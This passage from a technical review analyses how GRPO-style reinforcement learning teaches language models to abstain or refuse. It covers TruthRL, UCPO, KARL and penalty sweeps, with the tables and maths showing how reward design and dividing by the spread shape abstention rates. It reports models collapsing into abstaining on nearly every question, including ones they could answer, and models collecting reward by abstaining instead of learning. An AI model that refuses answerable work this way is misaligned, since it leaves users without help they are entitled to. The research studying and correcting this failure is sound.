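| Alignment (λ = 0.3) | 22.9 | 51.2 | 28.8 | 56.7 |
| Contrast (λ = −0.3) | 23.3 | 53.7 | 29.2 | 57.9 |

Contrast beat the anchor on pass@16 by 3.8 points with Qwen and 2.6 with Olmo, and Alignment beat it by 1.3 and 1.4. But the anchor did worse than plain GRPO. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to training with strategies in the prompt and testing without them. Contrast beat plain GRPO on pass@16 by 1.7 points with Qwen and about half a point with Olmo. Its pass@1 was about the same as plain GRPO's with Qwen and 2 points lower with Olmo. Larger offsets did not help. At λ = −0.7, Qwen's pass@16 fell to 47.0, below the anchor.

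Zhou and colleagues suggest that Contrast steers the model toward strategies that are more likely to succeed. However, they neither reward the strategy text nor train the model on it, so the strategy is part of the input. Each strategy in effect creates a separate prompt, and the subgroup's mean is that prompt's mean. The choice of λ then has almost no effect on the average update. Before division by the spread, the average update is 0.94 times the true gradient for Alignment, 0.97 for the anchor and 1.00 for Contrast. These differ because each rollout's own reward is part of its baseline.

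The gains must therefore come mostly from differences in noise, from the division, or from the path that training happened to take. A test by Zhou and colleagues fits this reading. When they shuffled the offsets among the strategies, Qwen's average pass@16 fell to about 48 for both directions, below the anchor's 50. They take this as evidence that the offset must match its own subgroup, but acknowledge that any badly matched offset might hurt. A mismatched offset also leaves the average update nearly unchanged but makes it noisier.

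*Plan Then Action* (2025), the source of Zhou and colleagues' sampling scheme, does train the model to learn which plans to propose. It rewards each plan by how often the answers that follow it are correct, so it compares approaches with one another, a comparison that training on fixed strategies leaves out.

### Abstaining and refusing

The theorem about strata also covers the earlier case of abstentions compared only with abstentions, but this is an inference that none of these experiments tested. If all abstentions earn the same reward, their stratum adds nothing to the update. The model can still learn to answer more accurately because its attempts are compared with one another, but nothing directly teaches it when to abstain.

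The designer can't fix this by changing the reward for abstaining. Raising it from 0 to 0.5, or lowering it to −0.5, moves the stratum's mean by the same amount, so every advantage stays the same. How often the model abstains then depends on side effects from the rest of training and on the KL anchor, if there is one. Blending in some of the ordinary advantage would let the reward for abstaining affect training again.

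A grader may score some refusals higher than others, for example because they explain the reason or suggest a safe alternative. Suppose a harmful request gets four refusals, two scoring 1.0 and two scoring 0.6, and four compliant answers scoring 0. With ordinary centering, the mean is 0.4 and the refusals' advantages add up to +1.6. Centering within strata instead gives the better refusals +0.2, the worse ones −0.2 and the compliant answers 0. The model learns to refuse more helpfully, but not to refuse harmful requests more often. For a harmless request, the same grouping would give no direct signal against refusing.

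Designers still have a reason to treat abstentions separately, because when all answers share a group mean, changing the reward for abstaining also changes the advantage of right answers. *TIAR* (2026) considers giving abstentions a reward of 1 − 2p̂, where p̂ is the estimated success rate on the question, so that the reward is higher on harder questions. If p̂ is 0.25, an abstention gets 0.5 instead of 0. With four abstentions among eight rollouts, the group mean rises by 0.25 and the centered advantage of every right answer falls by the same amount, which *TIAR* calls a coupling problem. In its experiments, a version with the shared mean lowered accuracy by 0.76% compared with TruthRL's fixed rewards, while a combined measure of how well the model abstained rose by only 0.15%.

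Before division by the spread, though, the advantage of every wrong answer falls by 0.25 too, so the gap between right and wrong answers stays the same. Their advantages relative to abstentions do change, and the model learns when to abstain through that comparison. A method that gives uncertain answers a separate channel, as *UCPO* (2026) does, must supply this signal another way.

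## Does comparison within a prompt teach a model to say "I don't know"?

Comparing answers to the same prompt can teach a model to say "I don't know" on questions it would probably get wrong, as long as abstaining is rewarded more than a wrong answer. How often the model abstains depends largely on the size of that reward, but also on what the model tries early in training and whether the method divides by the spread of rewards. Most of the evidence comes from models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

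### What TruthRL achieved

In experiments by Wei and colleagues, the model almost stopped abstaining when trained with a right-or-wrong reward, but it still abstained when trained with rewards of +1, 0 and −1. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
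| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-valued reward (TruthRL) | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

TruthRL halved the errors and lowered accuracy by 3.7 points compared with the right-or-wrong reward. Without retrieved documents, errors fell from 44.5% to 16.3%, and accuracy fell from 40.1% before training to 38.7%.

The model abstained selectively. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward answered wrongly nearly every time. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it abstained on only 2.7% and solved slightly more than before training. R-Tuning, a supervised method that trains a model to answer "I don't know" to questions it got wrong, abstained on 91% of the GSM8K problems.

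### The charge of bias

*UCPO* argues that GRPO's comparison is biased against abstention in strong models and toward it in weak ones. When most attempts succeed, the group mean is high and abstentions get a negative advantage. When most attempts fail, abstentions get a large positive advantage, so the model can collect reward without learning to solve anything.

To demonstrate this, the paper trained models with GRPO, using fixed rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 for an abstention. On math problems, Qwen3-8B stayed near 0% abstention throughout. The abstention rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is much weaker on these problems, rose to nearly 100% when abstaining earned 0.5 or more.

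A short calculation shows how much of this comes from the reward. Let r be the reward for abstaining, u the share of the group that abstains, and p the success rate among the other rollouts. The group mean is (1 − u)p + ur, so the centered advantage of an abstention is

r − (1 − u)p − ur = (1 − u)(r − p).

An attempt receives an average reward of p, its success rate, and an abstention receives r. Abstaining therefore has a positive advantage exactly when p is below r. This cutoff is called Chow's threshold, after C. K. Chow, who analyzed the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. The appendix of *UCPO* derives the same condition but treats the advantage's change of sign as a defect of the comparison.

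Much of the supposed bias therefore comes from the fixed reward. Llama solved about 19% of the mathematics test problems before training, so with r = 0.5 it would earn more by abstaining on most of them. On multiple-choice questions with r = 0.2, the same model never abstained. *UCPO* attributes this to a weak incentive, but even a random guess among four options earns 0.25 on average, so abstaining was never worthwhile.

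*UCPO* also objects that a high group mean penalizes abstaining even when the model's doubt was reasonable in that attempt. Suppose abstaining earns r = 0.5, the group mean is 0.85, and the model's reasoning has stalled at a point where a guess would be right 20% of the time. Abstaining then has an advantage of −0.35, while guessing averages −0.65, so training still favors abstaining over guessing at that point. It also discourages the steps that led there.

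The reward does not fully explain why Qwen almost never abstained in training. With r = 0.8, abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering on any question that the model gets right less than 80% of the time. Qwen must have had many such questions, since it solved only 46% of one of the five mathematics test sets.

A likely reason is that the model rarely abstained during training. Up to a constant factor, the average push on the log-odds of abstaining is u(1 − u)(r − p) per rollout, whether the baseline is the prompt mean or the batch mean. The push is about 25 times weaker at u = 1% than at u = 50%, and it is zero for a model that never or always abstains, so both extremes are hard to leave.

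### Separate channels and an adaptive gain

*UCPO* replaces the shared comparison with two channels. It compares right and wrong answers only with each other, using GRPO's formula. An abstention gets the advantage of a right answer multiplied by a gain,

γ = (1 − u) · w/(u + w) − u · p,

where w is the share of the whole group that is wrong. The first term raises the gain when errors outnumber abstentions, and the second lowers it when the model abstains often on questions it can answer.

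Suppose six of eight rollouts are right, one is wrong and one abstains. With GRPO and r = 0.5, the abstention gets an advantage of −0.90. Under *UCPO*, each right answer gets +0.41, and the abstention gets that value multiplied by a gain of 0.33, or +0.13. Training then encourages abstaining on a question that the model gets right in six of the seven rollouts where it answers. The paper proves that the abstention advantage is always positive when abstentions are rare enough, and presents this as a way to keep abstentions from disappearing.

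The method therefore changes the goal of training as well as the noise. With a fixed reward, the best policy on each question is to abstain always or never, depending on which side of the threshold the success rate falls. Under *UCPO*, abstention stops growing when γ reaches zero, which happens at an intermediate share:

| Success rate when answering | Best share of abstentions with r = 0.5 | Share at which γ = 0 |
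|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 72% |
| 50% | Any | 44% |
| 90% | 0% | 22% |

These shares follow from the basic formula. In the experiments, *UCPO* also averaged the gain with its batch mean and stretched the result, because eight rollouts give only a rough estimate.

The next table compares *UCPO* with ordinary right-or-wrong GRPO and with a fixed abstention reward of 0.5. Precision is the share of answered questions that the model gets right. The F1 score also penalizes leaving questions unanswered.

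| Model and task | GRPO: precision, F1 | Fixed reward: precision, F1 | *UCPO*: precision, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 75.6, 75.1 | 76.7, 74.8 | 79.6, 75.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 20.1, 20.1 | 24.9, 9.0 | 28.5, 22.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, multiple choice | 73.5, 73.0 | 77.0, 72.6 | 79.7, 70.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 49.3, 49.3 | 56.6, 45.3 | 58.6, 43.1 |

*UCPO* had the best precision in all four cases. Its F1 score was the best on mathematics but the worst on multiple choice, where abstaining lost it many correct answers. The multiple-choice questions on which the UCPO-trained Qwen model abstained were harder, but the GRPO-trained version still got 46% of them right, compared with 73% overall.

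The adaptive gain matters most for keeping abstention in check. Without it, Llama abstained on about 80% of questions in both kinds of task.

*TIAR* makes a smaller change, adding 1 − 2p to the advantage of each abstention and leaving the advantages of right and wrong answers as GRPO computes them. With rewards of +1, 0 and −1, abstaining already has a higher expected reward than answering exactly when p is below one half, so the addition strengthens the existing preference without moving the threshold. In a single run, *TIAR* had a better F1 score for abstention than TruthRL on 17 of 31 test sets, with almost the same accuracy.

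### Turning the abstention reward up and down

If the reward for abstaining determines when abstaining scores better than answering, raising it should make abstention more common. Wei and colleagues tried three values for it on CRAG, keeping +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested four on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with two smaller models. On this scale, an attempt with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, so Chow's threshold for an abstention reward a is (1 + a)/2.

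| Abstention reward | Chow's threshold | Llama-3.1-8B (Wei and colleagues) | Granite-3.3-2B (Jha and colleagues) | Qwen-3-4B (Jha and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 15.4% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | – | 7.0% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 24.0% | 78.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | – | 100% | 41.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 33.7% | – | – |

All three models abstained more often as the reward for abstaining rose. The zeros in the first row make sense, because a blind guess among four options succeeds 25% of the time. Before training, Granite got 47% of the questions right and Qwen 68%, which helps explain why Granite stopped answering at a much lower reward. At a reward of 0.3, Granite answered nothing, and even at 0 only 15% of its responses were right. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little.

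On open-ended mathematics, the same method did not teach Granite to abstain. With an abstention reward of −0.25, the model said "I don't know" in 0.03% of its answers before training and in none afterward. Jha and colleagues attribute this to too little exploration. When they first taught the model to abstain with supervised examples and then used a reward of −0.5, it abstained on 39% of the problems. Errors fell from 54% to 26%, and correct answers fell from 46% to 35%.

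A third sweep found a more abrupt change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with TruthRL on three sets of factual questions. At an abstention reward of −1, equal to the reward for an error, the model answered nearly every question. At −0.9, the share of questions it answered dropped sharply, and raising the reward further to 0 changed little. Yet at −0.9, abstaining earns a higher expected reward than answering only when the success rate is below 5%.

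Suppose a group contains four wrong answers, each with a reward of −1, and four abstentions. Centering gives each abstention an advantage of +0.05 if its reward is −0.9 and +0.5 if its reward is 0. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, so each abstention gets +1 in both cases. The size of the gaps between rewards can matter only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

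He et al. put the desired accuracy in the prompt and wanted one model to abstain more when the target was higher. With GRPO, the model behaved almost the same at every target. Their method still subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way increased its abstention rate from about 19% to about 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. The method also rescales the rewards, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the difference from GRPO comes from removing the division.

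Division cannot fully explain the switch either. In another sweep by Jha and colleagues, which also used GRPO but trained on mathematics after a supervised stage, abstention rose gradually from 5% at a reward of −0.95 to 98% at 0.25. The two experiments used different models, questions and training schedules, and neither shows which of these caused the different results.

### Giving up too early

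The order in which a model learns can also lead it to abstain too often. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, sampled eight answers per question from two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Among the groups that could teach a model when to abstain, most contained only abstentions and wrong answers. Every such group reinforces abstaining, and Gao and colleagues call the result an "abstention trap". In one run with rewards of +1, 0 and −1 and a batch size of 64, the model soon abstained on every question. Learning then stopped because all the answers in each group earned the same reward.

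In each of those groups, favoring abstention is correct given the model's current ability, but the tendency to abstain spreads to other prompts through the shared weights. A model that no longer attempts answers can't be rewarded for correct ones, so it doesn't learn to answer questions that it could have learned to answer. Training Llama with a right-or-wrong reward raised its accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, from 38.7% to 56.3%, so there was a good deal left to learn. Collapse was worst with the smallest batches, which give noisier updates and more of them per pass through the data.

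KARL changes both the reward and the training schedule. If at least one rollout in the group is right, right answers earn +1 and everything else, including abstentions, earns −1. If none is right, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers earn −1. In the first stage of training, half the questions use this rule and half use a plain right-or-wrong reward, which gives no signal when a group contains only errors and abstentions. In the second stage, all questions use KARL's rule.

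The new rule also encourages the model to answer when it is less likely to be right. An attempt earns +1 with probability p. When abstentions are rare, an abstention in a group of eight earns +1 only if the other seven attempts all fail, which has probability (1 − p)⁷. Before division by the spread, abstaining is therefore the better choice only when p is below about 20%, compared with 50% under TruthRL's rewards.

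The table shows results on Natural Questions. The last column is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which equals 100 times the average reward on TruthRL's scale.

| Model and reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, right-or-wrong | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthRL | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 |
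| Llama-3.1-8B, KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, right-or-wrong | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% | −26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthRL | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 2.1 |

With Llama, the KARL model scored higher on TruthRL's reward than the model trained directly on that reward. TruthRL training had therefore settled on a policy too cautious to maximize its own reward, which supports the idea of a trap. With Qwen, the TruthRL model scored higher even though it abstained on 83% of the questions, because the KARL model answered many more but got almost as many wrong as right.

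An ablation on Llama suggests that the schedule matters more than the new rule. Trained with the new rule from the start and no right-or-wrong questions, the model got 36.0% right and abstained on 50.0%, close to TruthRL's result. It stopped abstaining entirely when the first stage used only right-or-wrong questions, and the second stage could not restore abstention because the model no longer produced any to reinforce.

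The choice of training questions had an equally large effect. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama on questions it already answered correctly about 90% of the time, it abstained on 0.5% of the test questions and got 51% wrong. During training, it had seen few groups in which abstaining scored above the group average, and what it learned from easy questions carried over to hard ones.

### Does the model learn to tell what it knows?

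A model can raise its precision by answering fewer questions, so a fair comparison must hold the share of answered questions fixed. Zhang and colleagues held it fixed when comparing R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO, which they retrained from the same starting models on the same data. They used three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions, giving nine combinations.

The reference results come from models that always answer, with the answers given the lowest confidence by a separate estimator withheld. In the table, this estimator is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right. It withheld as many answers as the abstention-trained model did. The table shows error rates among answered questions, averaged over the nine combinations.

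| Abstention method | Its own error rate | Starting model with probe | Accuracy-trained model with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL (abstention reward 0) | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| *UCPO* | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

TruthRL was the only one of the three to beat the starting model with a probe. Zhang and colleagues then measured how much of its advantage came from better answers and how much from better choices about when to abstain. The starting model had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions on which TruthRL abstained. The figure was 84.6% when abstentions were chosen by an estimator that samples ten answers and measures how much their meanings differ, and 59.5% when they were chosen by a cruder measure, the average probability of the answer's tokens. TruthRL had learned to identify its likely errors about as well as a good outside estimator, and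 the rest of its advantage came from answering more questions correctly.

*UCPO* did worse here than its own paper suggests. With Qwen3-8B on the PopQA question set, it answered 41% of the questions and got 72% of those wrong, while TruthRL answered 20% and got 31% wrong. One possible cause is that *UCPO* discards every group that doesn't contain both a right and a wrong answer. The model then gets no training signal to abstain on questions where every attempt fails, which are the questions where abstaining is most useful. Zhang and colleagues also sampled five answers per question instead of the eight in the original experiments, which leaves fewer usable groups.

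The accuracy-trained model in the last column learned only from a right-or-wrong reward, which eliminates abstention, so the probe determined when to abstain. Across three abstention rewards, the model and probe together made fewer errors than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons. The probe also lets the user adjust the level of caution after training. Changing TruthRL's abstention reward from −0.5 to +0.5 moved the share of answered questions by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine combinations. In the ninth, the model answered more questions when the reward for abstaining was higher.

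## Can dividing by the spread erase the penalty for wrong answers?

Dividing by the spread can erase the effect of the penalty's size when a model answers a question so rarely that most groups contain at most one answer. A penalty of 10 then counts the same as a penalty of 1. The evidence is a proof and tests on a very small trained component. Full language models trained for the same paper stopped answering almost completely, but for a reason unrelated to the division.

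### What a penalty asks for

Suppose a right answer earns +1, a wrong answer −L and an abstention 0. If the model's answer is right with probability q, answering earns on average

q − L(1 − q) = (1 + L)q − L,

which is above zero when q is above L/(1 + L). This is Chow's threshold again, now set by the penalty for errors instead of the reward for abstaining. TruthRL's rewards correspond to L = 1 and a threshold of 50%. With L = 4.5 the threshold is 82%, and with L = 10 it is 91%. A designer who raises L wants a model that answers only when it is very likely to be right.

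### A lone answer among abstentions

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, work out what GRPO does with this rule when one rollout answers and the other G − 1 abstain. The answer's reward is either +1 or −L, and all the other rewards are 0. As with a lone success among failures, dividing by the spread cancels the size of the reward and keeps only its sign, so the answer's advantage is

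±√(G − 1).

Here the cancellation removes a number the designer chose on purpose. The table shows a lone answer in a group of eight, with L = 4.5 and a question on which the model's answers are right 70% of the time.

| Lone answer | Centering only | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.88 | +2.65 |
| Wrong | −3.94 | −2.65 |
| Average at q = 0.7 | −0.57 | +1.06 |

The model should abstain because 70% is below the 82% threshold. Centering pushes it to abstain, but GRPO pushes it to answer. When only one response in a group answers, the average advantage of answering under GRPO is (2q − 1)√(G − 1), which changes sign at q = 0.5 for every L. In these groups, the model is trained as if a correct answer scored +1, a wrong answer −1 and abstaining 0, so it is pushed to answer questions with q between 50% and 82%, when it should abstain.

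Dividing by the spread also distorts lenient penalties. With L = 0.25, answering raises the expected reward whenever q is above 20%, but in lone-answer groups GRPO discourages answering whenever q is below 50%.

### Group size sets how often the model answers

The penalty regains its effect when groups contain several answers, because right answers, wrong answers and abstentions can then appear together. Che and colleagues find that the change happens at an answer rate of about 1/G, where a group of G responses contains one answer on average. Well above that rate, in large groups, GRPO again pushes in the right direction, although harsher penalties strengthen the push only a little. In one of their calculations, with q = 0.3 and groups of 256, raising the penalty L from 1 to 50 roughly doubled the push toward abstaining, compared with an 87-fold increase without the division.

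For a question between the two thresholds, GRPO therefore discourages answering when answers are common and encourages it when they are rare. The answer rate settles where these two effects balance, which depends on the group size. For the question with q = 0.7 and L = 4.5, a sum over all possible groups gives an answer rate of about 72% with groups of eight and about 6% with groups of 64. Centering alone would take the answer rate to zero in both cases. Changing the group size to save compute would therefore change how often the model abstains on such questions, even if the reward stayed the same.

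The 72% also shows that "near 1/G" is only a rough guide. The balance point shrinks in proportion to 1/G only when groups are large, and it is higher for questions the model gets right more often. At q = 0.6, the balance point for groups of eight is about 21%. With the group sizes that many training runs use, the erased penalty can matter well before answers become rare. These figures assume that the answer rate for each question can be adjusted independently, which is not true of a language model whose weights are shared across questions.

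Discarding groups whose rewards are all equal, as DAPO does, does not solve the problem. If the model answers once in a thousand attempts, 99.2% of groups of eight contain only abstentions. Finding one usable group takes about 125 tries, and nearly every usable group contains exactly one answer, so the penalty L still has no effect. Each training step moves the model further, but Che and colleagues prove that the average movement per rollout is exactly the same with and without the filter. Discarding does weaken a KL anchor, because the anchor acts once per step and the same number of rollouts yields far fewer steps, though DAPO as published has no KL anchor.

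### Tests on a small gate

To check the theory, Che and colleagues trained a gate with four adjustable parameters to choose between answering and abstaining. Its only input was the difference between a frozen 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's scores for an "answer" token and an "abstain" token. They based the rewards on answers they had generated and graded beforehand, and tried wrong-answer penalties of 1, 4 and 9 and group sizes of 64 and 256.

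Below the transition, the push on the gate did not depend on the penalty at any answer rate tested. Making the groups four times larger moved the transition to an answer rate 3.79 times lower, close to the predicted factor of 4. Above the transition, theory predicts that the push is proportional to the square root of the answer rate under GRPO (an exponent of 0.5) and to the answer rate itself under centering (an exponent of 1). The measured exponents were 0.507 for GRPO and 0.951 for centering.

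These tests confirm the arithmetic on real success rates, but a gate with four parameters can't learn the subject, change its wording or do anything else that might compensate. The comparison with DAPO failed because so many groups were silent from the first step that the program used up its resampling budget. The claim about discarding therefore rests on the proof and on exact calculation.

### A collapse that the division did not cause

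For the full-model runs, Che and colleagues used RLOO, which does not divide by the spread, so that the advantage formula could not be responsible for a collapse. They trained all the weights of the 1.5-billion-parameter model on short factual questions with L = 4.5. The model got 15% to 35% of its attempts right on four fifths of the questions, and at least 90% right on the rest. The first token had to be either an "answer" or a "refuse" token, so they could read off the exact probability of answering.

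On 500 held-out questions of the high-accuracy kind, which the model should keep answering, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten steps in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When the program forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so forgetting does not explain the drop.

Che and colleagues found the cause with three pairs of runs. In one run of each pair, they removed the reward signal from the low-accuracy questions and kept everything else the same, including the random numbers. The median probability of answering stayed at 1.000 at every check in all three of those runs.

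The collapse therefore happens because training on some prompts changes the model's behavior on others. Abstaining is the right response to the low-accuracy questions, but the weights that control it also affect whether the model answers the rest. At accuracies of 25% and 95%, answering loses about 3.1 per hard question and gains about 0.7 per easy one, and there were four hard questions for every easy one. If all the questions acted equally on one shared tendency to answer, the pressure to abstain would initially be about 17 times as strong as the pressure to answer. Che and colleagues prove that a model with a separate adjustable answer rate for each question would instead settle close to Chow's rule.

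Such a run can look like progress on a training chart. The average reward starts below zero because the model answers questions incorrectly, and it climbs toward zero as the model stops answering.

### Why the KL anchor lets it happen

One might expect the KL anchor to pull the model back toward its starting behavior. Let s be the probability of answering, v its log-odds, v₀ the log-odds before training and β the strength of the anchor. For a single question, the force on v is

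s(1 − s) · [(1 + L)q − L − β(v − v₀)].

The first part of the bracket comes from the reward and the last from the anchor. Both are multiplied by s(1 − s), which goes to zero as the model stops answering. When the model answers one question in 10,000, this factor is 2,500 times smaller than when it answers half of them. The same factor made abstention hard to learn for a model that never tried it, and here it also stops the anchor from working as a safeguard. At the end of the 1.5-billion-parameter runs, the measured reward gradient was zero and the anchor's gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the paired run, where the model still answered, the reward gradient was 108.

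The anchor's penalty for never answering is also finite. A model that starts out answering 88% of questions and stops answering altogether incurs a penalty of about 2.1β, or roughly 0.1 points of reward at the strong setting of β = 0.05. The penalty stays finite because the usual KL term averages over the trained model's behavior, and a silent model almost never samples the answers it has lost. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction, averaged over the starting model's behavior, would make the penalty grow without limit as the model stopped answering.

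A model that has stopped answering can start again. In a single run of a model with 7 billion parameters, the probability of answering collapsed by step 10 and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. It recovered somewhere between steps 6,310 and 7,943, and ended with a median of 1.0 and a mean of 0.65. In theory, the model recovers once it has learned to separate questions worth answering from the rest. The weak gradient makes this learning slow, and the time to recovery is extremely sensitive to how much separation the model needs. None of the runs with smaller models recovered within 8,000 steps.

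### Why TruthRL did not collapse

TruthRL used GRPO with abstention rewards and still ended with a model that answered most questions. Che and colleagues give two reasons for this. First, with L = 1, the effective penalty of 1 matches the intended penalty, so dividing by the spread doesn't change the threshold. Second, the collapse they describe requires that answering every question loses points on average, which may not hold for curated questions or when the prompt includes retrieved documents. The second reason is consistent with TruthRL's Llama results, since with retrieved documents the model started with more right answers than wrong ones, though only slightly more.

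L = 1 is not safe in general, though. The "abstention trap" that Gao and colleagues ran into happened under the same rewards.

Che and colleagues built their question mixture to satisfy the condition for collapse and used one family of models. They gave the model a single token for refusing, so they did not test refusals that follow a page of reasoning. Their analysis of the division also leaves out the cap on probability ratios and the small constant that many programs add to the standard deviation.

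### Varying the penalty without the division

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained separate models with different penalties for wrong answers, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They used Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the spread, with eight rollouts per prompt. The theory predicts that the penalty should keep its effect without that division, and it did. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model on hard competition mathematics and a 1.7-billion-parameter model on medical exam questions.

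| Penalty L | Chow's threshold | Math: abstained | Math: right when answering | Medical: abstained | Medical: right when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.1% | 88.6% | 0.0% | 50.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 6.1% | 93.3% | 46.2% | 59.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 8.2% | 93.4% | 78.9% | 75.5% |
| 5 | 83% | 13.0% | 94.0% | 92.8% | 87.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 34.4% | 95.8% | 99.6% | – |

The questions that the models skipped are stronger evidence than the totals. Mohamadi and colleagues tested the model trained with no penalty on the mathematics problems that each of the other models usually skipped. It got 34% right on the problems skipped by the L = 1 model, 55% for L = 5, and 75% for L = 10. Each figure is below the threshold for that value of L. An effective penalty of 1 would not have favored skipping problems that a model could get right 75% of the time.

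The medical model with L = 5 answered only 7% of questions, or fewer than one per group of eight on average. At this rate, GRPO would be most likely to turn the penalty of 5 into a penalty of 1. But Mohamadi and colleagues did not repeat the sweep while dividing by the spread, so their results fit the theory but don't test its main claim.

Two of the models abstained on almost everything. For the medical model trained with L = 10, this was close to the best it could do, because it would have needed to be right 91% of the time to break even by answering, and none of the medical models reached that accuracy even on the questions they chose to answer. A logic-puzzle model trained with L = 20 also stopped answering and so earned nothing, although the puzzle model trained with L = 10 would have earned 0.56 per puzzle under the same L = 20 penalty. The L = 20 model therefore earned much less than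 it could have, even though its training used neither division by the spread nor a KL anchor. The L = 10 puzzle model nearly stopped answering too, abstaining on 97% of the easier puzzles around step 80 before dropping back to about 10% by step 300.

The size of the penalty also mattered in another sweep without the division. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, 70% of which it got right at the start. At that accuracy, answering every problem breaks even at a penalty of L = 2.3. The model kept answering when the penalty was about 2.9, but when it was about four times the break-even value, the model ended up answering at most 3% of the problems. They also calculate that dividing by the standard deviation would move the threshold by an amount that depends on the group size and on how much success rates vary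 between problems.

A penalty can also fail to teach abstention under centering alone, if the model never abstains. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, score a right answer 1 − τ, a wrong one −τ and an abstention 0, which is the same rule on a different scale. Raising τ lowers the reward of every answer equally, so subtracting the mean removes the change in a group where all the rollouts answer. Under the +1 and −L version, a higher penalty in such a group only widens the gap between right and wrong answers.

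Terven and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model with leave-one-out baselines and without dividing by the spread, and compared groups of four with groups of eight. The groups of eight scored 0.008 higher on average, with a 99% interval from −0.023 to +0.034, so group size made no clear difference. We would expect this if abstention depends on group size only because of the division, but the interval is so wide that the result is weak evidence.

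Stating the penalty in the prompt had little effect in either study. When Terven and colleagues raised the requested threshold from 65% to 85%, their model answered only 2 percentage points fewer questions. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model with varying penalties written into the prompt, and its abstention rate changed by 8 points across a range of penalties where the rates of separately trained models differed by 34 points.

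### Answering everything and reporting confidence

The repair that Che and colleagues propose is to remove abstention from training. The model must answer every question and also report a confidence c between 0 and 1. After training, the system withholds answers whose confidence is below Chow's threshold, so the penalty never enters the advantages. Their reward is

2 · Y + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term, known as the Brier score, is best on average when c equals the true chance of being right. Because the model always reports a number, there is no answer rate that can fall to zero and take the gradient with it.

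The reward needs a term for being right, with a weight above 1. With the squared term alone, a model that reports 30% confidence and has a 30% chance of being right earns 0.79 on average, while one that gives a surely wrong answer with zero confidence earns the maximum of 1. Training could then make the model less accurate on hard questions while keeping its stated confidence accurate.

On the same mixture of questions, three training runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model raised the share of answers that clear the threshold from 47% to between 78% and 81%. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the average squared error of the reported confidence fell from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run of a 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% of answers clearing the threshold, 94% accuracy and an average squared error of 0.05. At both sizes, the confidence came from a small linear readout of the model's internal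 activations. Che and colleagues did not test confidence that the model states in words.

Mohamadi and colleagues compared training a model to abstain with training it to state its confidence, and training it to abstain worked better. They trained the confidence model on the same mathematics problems, using a method by Damani and colleagues that combines correctness with a Brier-style score. For each penalty, they withheld answers whose stated confidence was below the matching threshold. With a penalty of zero, the confidence model did as well as the model trained with that penalty. At L = 10, it got 42.7% of problems right and 2.6% wrong, while the model trained to abstain got 62.9% right and 2.8% wrong. Many of the confidence model's correct answers were withheld because their stated confidence was below the required 91%.

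## Does the comparison make models state too much confidence?

Dividing by the spread of a group's scores can train a model to report probabilities that are far too extreme, even when the reward favors accurate ones. This happens when a single event determines the score of every rollout in the group. Subtracting the group's mean does not have this effect. The evidence comes from models that report a number, and none of the studies below tests whether the same happens when models express doubt in words.

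### Predicting a yes-or-no outcome

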